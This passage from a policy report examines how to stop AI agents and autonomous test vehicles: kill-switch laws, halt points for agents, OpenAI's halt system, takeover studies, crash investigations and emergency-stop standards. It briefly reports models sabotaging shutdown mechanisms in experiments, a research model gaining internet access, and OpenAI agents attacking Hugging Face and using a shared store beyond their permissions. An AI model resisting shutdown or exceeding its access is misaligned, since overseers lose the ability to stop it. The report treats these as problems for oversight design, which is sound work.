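In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. If the power is vaguely defined, an official may hesitate during an attack, unsure of having it, or could use it against a company the government dislikes.

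The objection applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the official and lists the measures, than to California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act. Their triggers, "an emergency" and "serious and immediate danger", are what Bureau of AI calls "standards of judgment, not measurements". But a precise trigger could miss some failures, since nobody can list every way a new system might go wrong. Regulators in other fields already act on judgment. In 2019, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes.

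Limiting the order is a better answer to vagueness. Perez would require each order to state its reasons, the activity it stops, and the conditions for resuming, and to expire quickly unless renewed. Companies would also get a prompt review. Under rules like these, the June directive would at least have had a published justification and an end date.

Stopping a widely used model can also hurt people who depend on it. A hospital might lose the software it uses to sort patients, and a bank might be unable to authorise payments. These risks are a serious reason to be cautious about emergency powers over released models, and to require such institutions to keep a basic service going without AI.

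Both objections are much weaker against a testing condition. Few people outside the company rely on a model that is still being tested, so a mistaken stop mainly wastes some of the developer's time and computing. The developer's own staff can hold the power to stop a test, which avoids giving it to a politician. A rule could let them use it on mere suspicion, without having to define an emergency, much as a safety driver can brake without proving that a crash was coming. The government would need a separate power only if the company refused to stop.

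Someone must also be able to carry out a shutdown order. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, whom Perez cites, argue that incident reports may go to state agencies with limited authority and without the expertise to respond. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 doesn't specify what the office should do with them. Giving the office the power to order a shutdown would address its limited authority, but it would also need engineers who could tell whether a company's explanation made sense.

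### What "physical" control means for a model

California's vehicle rules require a test driver to be able to take "active physical control". This makes sense because the car is one object and the driver is sitting in it. A large AI model has no single place where a person can take control. Copies of it run on many processors at once, often in several data centres, and shutting down one centre may only move the work to another. If the model is part of an agent, a separate program turns its outputs into actions, and that program may run on another company's computers.

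Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt such an agent.

| Where the stop acts | What it may leave behind | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | A program that retries or finds another route | Deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | A program that somebody or something can restart elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
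| The servers running the model | A program still carrying out earlier instructions | Model provider |
| The processors | No routine way to stop them yet; export controls cover who can acquire them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Damaged records, and effects on other systems | Utility or data centre |

None of the surveyed laws in force covers the servers, processors or power supply. None of the six stops can recall a message or payment that has already gone through.

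Cutting the power is therefore the most physical of these options and one of the bluntest. It can cut off other customers who share the equipment and destroy logs that investigators would need. Its advantage is that it works independently of the model, which matters because some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments. Ordinary software that the model can't alter can provide much of the same independence by cancelling the passwords and digital keys that let the agent's program use other services. The program then can't act through those services, whatever the model writes.

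Some researchers have proposed processors that keep running only if a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. The processors would stop by default, like a test car that must halt when it loses contact with its remote operator. This could help when nobody notices a problem in time, provided that whoever renews the authorisation has independent evidence about what the system is doing, because renewals will otherwise become automatic.

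A company testing its own agent usually controls the model, the program and the connections between them, and often the servers too. After release, it may have to coordinate with customers and cloud companies in several countries to stop the agent. A stop is therefore easiest to provide during testing, which is a practical reason to require one then. In the July test, though, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. A list of stopping points written before the test could easily have missed that store.

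A rule for AI tests should say which of these stops must work and in what order. Cutting an agent's outside connections first would often make sense, because this limits new harm and keeps the records intact. The company could then stop the model's output, and cut the power only if everything else had failed. The company should also plan for unfinished work, because stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. An agent halted while moving customer records from one database to another might leave them in neither.

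### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Companies can build such systems without a law. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found commitments to delay or withhold development or deployment, but no provision for halting a model already running. OpenAI has since reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that a central system can stop the model output of a training or evaluation job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

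OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews resemble a staged permit, in which a regulator reduces the required human role as evidence builds up, but OpenAI grants its own permission.

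Thirty-five seconds would be far too slow to stop a car in traffic. Whether it is fast enough for an AI test depends on what the model can reach. A model that can only write to an isolated computer will probably do little damage in that time. On the open internet, 1,200 agents each taking one action per second could take 42,000 actions before the halt was complete. Removing internet access therefore reduces the harm that can happen before the halt takes effect, much as a speed limit reduces the harm a car can do before a safety driver stops it.

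The 35-second figure also covers only the time after someone gives the order to stop. In the July incident, OpenAI took four days to learn that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, nearly 10,000 times as long as the halt would have taken. A regulator that copied the figure into a testing rule would limit only the shorter delay. It would need separate requirements for how quickly the company must detect a problem and who has the authority to order a halt overnight.

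## Drivers who take over from the vehicle

A safety driver, like a company halting an AI test, has to notice a problem before intervening, but in traffic the driver has only a few seconds to do both. Most experiments measure how fast drivers respond to an alarm or an obvious event, so they provide much less evidence about how well a safety driver notices a failure that triggers no alarm.

### The steps of a takeover

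Suppose a test car fails to slow for a van that has stopped in its lane. The safety driver then has to do five things:

1. Notice the van, and notice that the car is not braking.
2. Understand how fast the gap is closing and what else is nearby, such as a motorcycle in the next lane.
3. Decide whether to brake, steer or do both.
4. Act, which may first mean moving a foot to the pedal or a hand to the wheel.
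5. Regain stable control, so that the car is at a safe speed and distance from everything around it.

At 60 km/h the car travels almost 17 metres per second. If the first four steps take 2.5 seconds, it travels about 42 metres before braking begins. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, then takes about 20 metres more. The table shows what happens if the van is 50 metres away when the takeover starts.

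| Time before braking | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 25 m | 45 m | Stops 5 m short of the van |
| 2.0 seconds | 33 m | 53 m | Hits the van at 24 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds | 42 m | 62 m | Hits the van at 46 km/h |
| 3.0 seconds | 50 m | 70 m | Hits the van at 60 km/h |

Taking over half a second later can mean a serious injury instead of a dented bumper. A regulator can learn little from an average takeover time without also knowing how much the times vary.

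### Answering an alarm

The largest review, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Each study measured the time from an alarm, or from an event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different experimental conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

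That standard deviation describes how much the averages differed between conditions, not how much individual drivers differed. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages suggest. They also note that the review covered how quickly people took over, not how well. A permit that assumed a takeover time of 2.7 seconds would leave no margin for slower drivers.

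The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the conditions that Zhang and colleagues rated as highly urgent and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low.

Some studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. A car at 60 km/h travels about 22 metres in those 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. They were 1.41 seconds faster with an audible alarm than with a purely visual one, and 1.19 seconds slower if their eyes had been closed beforehand, though only a few studies tested either effect.

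Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. A safety driver whose hands hover over the wheel should be faster at step 4, but not necessarily at the first three steps.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers using Level 2 systems on real roads. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. Among takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began before the system switched off.

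In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value in the five seconds after the switch was lower than in the five seconds before. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the driver has braked hard enough. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The calculation above is therefore somewhat optimistic, since it assumes full braking from the first touch of the pedal.

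### Noticing a silent failure

In an experiment with an alarm, the equipment has already done step 1 for the driver. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the 2019 review came from conditions without an alarm, and even in those, timing began with an event in front of the driver. Their mean was 2.40 seconds, slightly shorter than with an alarm. But experiments without an alarm tended to involve Level 2 systems, whose drivers had to watch the road anyway. When researchers tested both conditions in the same experiment, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with an alarm.

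A safety driver often has no clear event to react to, because a car that has not yet braked for a pedestrian may be about to brake. If the driver intervenes every time, many of the takeovers will be needless and some may cause crashes, but waiting one more second at 60 km/h lets the car travel another 17 metres.

Watching for rare failures is also hard in itself. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), summarises research showing that people monitor automation poorly in settings such as air traffic control and simulated industrial plants. People are also worse at detecting a failure when the system seldom fails. The NTSB calls this loss of attention "automation complacency".

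Important failures can become rare. In Waymo's testing around Phoenix, operators averted about one contact every 210,000 miles, according to simulations of what would have happened if they had not taken over. At an average of 20 mph, that is one in about 10,500 hours of driving, or roughly five years of full-time work. Operators took over for lesser reasons at least once every 11 hours or so, which gave them practice with the controls but little practice at spotting a dangerous failure.

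### The Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB's report concerns the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car had a working override, which the operator could use by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm alerted her that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But when the system failed to recognise the pedestrian, it gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

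| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve about 74 metres from the impact point; predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | System classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
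| 1.2 | System detects an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Steers left, which switches the system off |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her. Even an alarm at the start of the delay would have come too late for most people to react. The more serious problem was that the operator was the main safeguard for the preceding four seconds, when the system had not yet detected the need for one.

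The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It estimated that hard braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time. That is less than the mean time of 2.25 seconds for urgent takeovers in the experiments. The estimate seems to come from subtracting the time needed to stop from the time left before impact. A calculation based on distance gives about 2.6 seconds, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Either way, even a good safety driver would have had little time to spare.

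This operator streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It may also have been simple misconduct, since the streaming began before the car reached a public road. The two explanations are compatible. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may have taught her that looking away usually had no consequences.

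Uber could have seen what the operator was doing from a camera in the car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

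### Two Waymo crashes in 2018

In June 2018, a Waymo safety driver alone in a minivan appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. He unwittingly switched off the automated system by touching the accelerator, and the minivan hit a freeway median, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which relays reporting by The Information. TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (2018) adds that he did not react to the bell that marks the change to manual driving, or to a second audible alert. No one was injured.

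Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018) blamed the driver entirely and argued that the system had not failed, because he had overridden it by accident. That may be fair to the driving software, but the override is also part of the test vehicle, and it gave control to a man who was asleep.

The Waymo driver who swerved away from a car and into a motorcyclist's path in October was awake and reacted quickly. Waymo's accident report, quoted in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, says he took control "out of an abundance of caution". He had not seen the motorcycle passing on his right, although Waymo says the automated system was tracking it. His problem was at step 2, so a faster takeover would not have helped.

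Uber had a similar case before the Tempe crash. An oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. Steering away may still have been the right choice, since a head-on collision could have been much worse.

### Comparing the remedies

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each remedy would have prevented the crashes in Tempe and at Waymo.

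| Remedy | Tempe | Waymo, June | Waymo, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person in the car | Probably | Probably | Perhaps, if watching the right-hand lane |
| Four-hour limit on driving | No | No | Unlikely |
| Camera that detects inattention | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| More training | Doubtful | No | Perhaps |
| Controls that resist accidental use | No | Probably | No |

#### Two-person crews

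Uber had two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017. It then had one operator both watch the road and record events on a tablet. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection and increased the demands on the remaining operator. The second person could not always watch the road, because the job involved working on a laptop, but having a colleague in the car would discourage most operators from streaming a television show.

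Uber went back to two people when it resumed testing in December 2018, and Waymo put two drivers in its night-time tests after the June crash. Each change was a reaction to an accident, not an experiment that measured the benefit of a second person.

In the earlier illustration of the decision rule, one safety driver catches 80% of an early system's 20 dangerous failures per 100,000 miles. If a second person independently catches 80% of those the driver misses, the pair prevents 3.2 more crashes over that distance. At $200,000 in extra wages, each of those crashes costs about $62,500 to prevent. For the mature system, with 0.5 failures and a 50% chance of each person catching one, the cost rises to $1.6 million. The real benefit is probably smaller, since the same long, dull shift can make both people inattentive, and a passenger who can only shout adds another delay. A regulator would have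 good reason to require a second person for early prototypes, but less reason to keep requiring one as the system matures.

#### Shift limits

Uber's operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a break after no more than four and a half. After the crash, the company cut this to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

The new limit would not have prevented either of the first two crashes in the table. The Tempe operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Waymo's driver reportedly dozed off after about an hour. Shift limits are cheap and help with tiredness that builds up during the day, but a driver's attention can fail long before the limit, and the limits can't ensure that drivers arrive rested.

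#### Watching the driver

Uber's later test cars had a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The chime helps because people are much better at responding to an alarm than at noticing that their attention has lapsed.

In the Tempe crash, the operator's last look down began six seconds before impact. A chime set to sound after three seconds of looking down would have left her three seconds to respond, exactly as long as she had taken to answer the earlier alarm, so it might have come too late. But she looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. Earlier chimes might have discouraged her from looking down, and a supervisor could have ended the run.

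The other 16 looks would not have triggered the chime. A good rule would therefore count the total time spent looking away as well as the length of each look. The Waymo driver's failure to respond to two alerts is a reason to also require that the car slow down and stop when the driver does not respond.

#### Training

SAE International's J3018, a voluntary guide to testing prototypes on public roads, covers safety-driver training. Training can make drivers faster at taking over, as the one-second gain from a single previous takeover suggests. It can also teach them a safer default response, such as braking before steering when they have not checked the next lane.

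Training does much less to keep drivers attentive. Uber's operator had completed a three-week programme that included closed-course practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. The NTSB found that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the Tempe crash. Afterwards, Uber added training on distraction and communication between the two people in the car, but it made so many changes at once that nobody could say how much the training contributed.

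#### Controls that resist accidental use

An override should be easy to use deliberately but hard to use by mistake. These aims conflict because extra steps that stop a sleeping driver from switching the system off will also slow an alert one. Uber's system disengaged if the operator pressed the accelerator or even unfastened the seat belt.

A regulator can ease the conflict by treating the controls differently. The brake should always work at once, because pressing it by mistake usually does limited harm. Turning the wheel should work too, since it usually means somebody has a hand on it. Few emergencies require the driver to speed up, so pressing the accelerator could leave the system steering until the driver also took hold of the wheel. This would probably have kept Waymo's minivan in its lane in June, and would have hindered an alert driver very little.

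#### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic braking can also back up the safety driver. Volvo simulated how the Tempe car's standard system would have responded if Uber had left it on. In the simulation, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, the system also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. The brakes in Volvo's simulation came on 1.4 seconds before impact, which is too late for most people to start taking over.

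This system works without a person's attention, so a permit should normally require it alongside the safety driver. Uber had switched it off partly because Uber's radar could interfere with Volvo's, but Uber's engineers solved that problem after the crash.

### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put employees in the front passenger seat with a control that could stop the car. Electrek (2025) argued that moving them out of the driver's seat was "purely for optics" and reduced safety, because a driver has more ways to correct a mistake. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* reported that an employee who needed to drive had to get out and change seats, often with the car stopped in the middle of the road.

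Stopping was enough in at least two cases. Futurism reported that in June 2025 a robotaxi was pulling over to drop off a passenger while a UPS truck was reversing into the same space, and the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the car's touchscreen in time to avoid a collision. In July a passenger said that a robotaxi had failed to detect an approaching train at a railway crossing, and that the monitor had stopped the car until the train had passed (Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*). If the car had already been on the tracks, stopping could have been the worst response, and the monitor could not have driven it clear.

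A stop control is also poorly suited to smaller errors, because a monitor in the passenger seat cannot steer a drifting car back into its lane as a person at the wheel could. The monitor can only stop the car where it is or let it continue. Fortune (2025) described videos from the service's first day in which cars drove erratically and sometimes broke traffic laws with a monitor aboard.

A monitor was present in all 17 Robotaxi crashes that Tesla reported to the federal regulator for July 2025 to March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, Alvarez (2026) attributes eight of the crashes to other road users, most of whom hit a stationary Tesla. Remote operators were driving in two more. One of the remaining seven involved a dog that ran into the road, and another followed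 a punctured tyre.

In the other five, the car hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. It hit the hitch at 18 mph and the rest at 6 mph or less. In principle a monitor could have stopped the car each time, but a gap of a few centimetres is hard to judge, especially behind the car or on its far side. The car's left-hand mirror touched the tow truck, on the far side from an American passenger seat. The reports do not include the monitor's seating position.

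Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports 19 crashes with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars covered nearly two million miles through September, or about one crash every 83,000 miles. The earlier estimate for cars with monitors was one every 57,000 miles.

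This doesn't show that the monitors were useless, because Tesla's software may have improved and the company chose when and where to run cars without a monitor. Both counts include crashes that other drivers caused and omit collisions that a monitor prevented, such as the one with the UPS truck. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but without monthly mileage it is impossible to tell whether the cars were getting worse or driving more.

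Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat when the Austin service expanded onto highways. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggests that regulation may better explain the timing, but the danger of stopping in a fast lane is also a good reason for the move. A regulator that accepts a passenger-seat monitor should therefore limit the test to roads where stopping in lane is usually safe.

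Tesla can't make the same move in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin in early September 2026, and NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

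## Stop buttons and termination systems

A person riding in a car without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab, may have only a stop control. Engineers have fitted such controls to factory machines, trains and rockets for decades. Several accidents show that a stop can work as its designers intended and still fail to protect the people who depend on it.

### What the machinery standard requires

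The international standard for emergency stops is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850. It requires that a single human action, such as hitting a button, start the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with protective functions such as fire suppression. Afterwards, no start command may work until a person resets the stop by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, explains that the button must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it "without thinking".

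The standard's most demanding clause requires designers to make the stop safe enough that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing the button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to weigh those effects, so the designer has to do it in advance.

ISO wrote the standard for machinery, not road vehicles, but this clause shows a weakness in many test cars. For example, a Tesla monitor has to check that the robotaxi is not on a railway crossing before pressing stop. This is another reason to keep such tests off routes where a sudden stop is dangerous.

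ISO also treats an emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and relied on the operator instead.

### Three ways to stop

A companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. A manual from the motor maker JVL gives the definitions:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
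- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the manufacturer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 is presumably excluded because it leaves the power on, so the machine can start moving again. The American standard for industrial machines, NFPA 79, uses the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

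Cutting the power to a robot arm can make its movement less predictable. According to a robot manual on ManualsLib, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path and then loses power. Someone standing just outside that path may be safer with the slower stop. Some equipment also has to keep its power during a stop. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which would release the part it is holding if it lost power.

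The right category depends on the safe state, which is very different for a robot arm, a shuttle and an aircraft.

| Machine | Power cut at once | Controlled stop, then power cut | Controlled stop, power kept on | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Stops fast but may leave its path | Stays on its path | Holds its load but could move again | Motionless, with any load secure |
| Moving shuttle | Rolls on unless the brakes apply themselves | Slows at a rate passengers can withstand | Can still move out of danger | Stationary, away from traffic |
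| Aircraft in flight | Glides or falls | Possible only after landing | A multirotor drone can hover until its battery runs low | On the ground, in a suitable place |

For the robot arm, the safe state is almost the same as being switched off. The shuttle also has to be in the right place, and may need power to get there. An aircraft needs power or careful gliding until it lands, so a button that only cut the power would usually increase the danger. ISO 13850 exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce their risk, and most aircraft in flight would fit that description. A regulator of aircraft tests would do better to require a command to land or, for a small drone, a parachute.

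Chemical plants have a similar problem. Perez explains that cutting power to a reactor can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order. Many plants also have automatic controllers that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers commonly design these controllers so that a loss of power or signal also brings the process to a safe state.

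### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle made by the French company Navya began carrying passengers around a 0.6-mile loop in downtown Las Vegas. It had no steering wheel or pedals. A truck reversing into an alley hit it the same day.

NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) describes a shuttle that stopped as designed. It detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about three metres away. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution, but the shuttle was already moving at less than 1 mph, so the button made almost no difference. The truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved to get the driver's attention, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it. No one was injured.

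The attendant needed a hand-held controller to sound the horn or move the shuttle, but it was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual control but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched the policy of Keolis, which ran the service.

The truck took 11 seconds to cover roughly three metres. With the controller already in his hand, the attendant could have tried the horn at once. If the road behind was clear, he might also have had time to reverse a few metres at walking pace.

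The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the truck driver reversed and expected the shuttle to stop far enough away. It listed as a contributing cause that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. But when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be where they could take control if needed. An official who accepted that assurance without inspecting the shuttle could easily have missed both the storage space and the policy. After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip, which would have cost nothing to require from the beginning.

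The crash also shows why a vehicle needs more than the kind of emergency stop used on factory machines. ISO 13850 requires a machine to stay stopped until somebody resets it. That is sensible for a metal press, but it could leave a shuttle in the path of a truck. A permit for a vehicle without a steering wheel should therefore require both a stop button and a quick way to drive the vehicle out of the way.

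### The EasyMile suspension

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by another French company, EasyMile, was pulling away from a stop in Columbus, Ohio, when it braked suddenly at 7.1 mph. One of the two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. According to Smart Columbus' *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024), the shuttle braked automatically, without anyone pressing a button, because its steering had deviated slightly from what its safety rules allowed.

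Five days later, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The shuttles could still run on public roads without passengers.

In *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension*, EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and argued that subways and trams brake more abruptly. A shuttle that may have a steering fault shouldn't carry on as normal, but this one didn't necessarily have to brake so sharply. From 7.1 mph, a vehicle braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 0.7 metres. At a gentler 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.5 metres. The difference could save a pedestrian who steps in front of the shuttle, but would rarely matter after a small steering error on a clear road. A shuttle should therefore be able to stop gently as well as hard.

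EasyMile changed the command that had caused the stop and agreed to add seat belts, signs, audio warnings and more operator training. The seat belts are probably the most useful addition for passengers, because they don't rely on a person remembering to hold on. Smart Columbus said the changes would make sudden stops rarer but not eliminate them. The shuttle's sensors could still react to an insect or another vehicle's exhaust.

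The stop was automatic, but an attendant could have injured the same passenger by pressing a button that braked just as sharply. A regulator using the decision rule should count such injuries among the harms an override causes, even without a collision. These injuries also give attendants a reason to hesitate before pressing the button, and ISO's clause is meant to prevent that hesitation.

### The escalator at Davis station

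An escalator's stop button is about as simple as an override can be. The danger is usually visible, and anyone may press the button without permission or training. Yet in the Boston-area accident that led to a campaign about stop buttons, riders passed a marked button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it.

Perez gives the details from surveillance video and press reports. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Most riders used the staircase alongside, though two tugged at him briefly before leaving. Nobody called for help until near the end of the twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

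The button had the markings and signs that the law requires. Indifference cannot be the whole explanation either, because the two riders who tugged at him were trying to help. They may not have noticed the button or connected it with what they were seeing. Untrained people need to see a stop button and also understand, in a frightening moment, that they should press it and are allowed to.

Making a button more obvious also makes people more likely to press it for fun. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Washington's escalators also had a "glide stop", which slowed them to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), but only for non-emergency stops. A gentler emergency stop would make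 pranks less dangerous, so the authority could advertise the button more freely. But the extra movement could badly hurt somebody already caught in the steps.

When everyone can stop a machine, each person may leave it to someone else. A testing permit can avoid this by assigning the job to one trained person while keeping a button within the passengers' reach. California adopted a similar arrangement for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This lets whoever notices a danger first report it, but leaves a difficult shutdown to someone who knows how to carry it out.

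### Destroying a rocket to stop it

A rocket in flight cannot pull over as a car can, so stopping it safely means making the wreckage fall in an area already cleared of people. For launches that could seriously endanger the public, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a flight termination system, which typically breaks the rocket apart with explosives or cuts off its engines. This is the strictest common example of a stop mechanism that a company must have before a test.

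In the traditional design, the rocket's termination system has its own radio receivers, batteries and explosive charges, with duplicates of the critical parts. Because the system is separate from the guidance system, it should still work if the guidance computer fails. This separation would matter even more for an AI system that might resist being stopped.

A safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and can send a command to destroy it. Before launch, specialists work out how far the rocket can stray before its debris could reach people. If it crosses that limit, the officer must destroy it, however valuable the cargo. Setting the limit in advance prevents an argument during the flight, when there is no time for one, and protects the officer from pressure to give an expensive rocket a few more seconds.

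Many newer rockets carry a computer that applies such criteria automatically. Strictly speaking, this is not an override, because people set the limits beforehand and no one acts during the flight. The method works well for rockets because engineers can define most of the danger by position and speed. No equally simple limit can detect that a car has misread a cyclist, although a similar device could enforce a speed limit or keep a test car inside its permitted area.

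The FAA's reliability requirement is a probability of at least 0.999, at 95% confidence, which means the evidence must support a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand. It applies when a foreseeable failure of the rocket would be expected to cause more than 0.01 casualties. Proving this reliability by destroying rockets would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so companies rely on component tests, duplicated parts and analysis. The testing rules for vehicles in California, Nevada and the District of Columbia set no comparable figure for an override.

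#### Starship's delayed break-up

SpaceX first launched its complete Starship rocket from southern Texas on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost its steering and began to tumble. Its automatic termination system gave the destruct command, and SpaceX later reported that all the detonators had fired as expected. But Elon Musk estimated that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. At 500 metres per second, a rocket would travel 20 kilometres in that time.

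The command and the detonators had worked, but the rocket had not stopped. This system would have passed a test that checked only whether the charges fired. Testers would make the same mistake with a car if they confirmed that the stop button sends a signal but did not measure how far the car travels before stopping.

The FAA did not allow another launch until SpaceX had investigated and dealt with the safety problems. When the agency closed the investigation in September 2023, it listed 63 corrective actions. Some concerned leaks, fires and the launch pad, and others included more analysis and testing of the automatic flight safety system. SpaceX strengthened the system and qualified it again. On the second flight, that November, the system destroyed the upper stage after a fire on board caused the stage to break the flight rules.

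The delayed break-up injured nobody, but the FAA still required SpaceX to correct the fault before the next flight. A vehicle regulator could likewise suspend a test whenever an override takes longer than the permit allows, even if the car hits nothing.

### Turning the lessons into permit conditions

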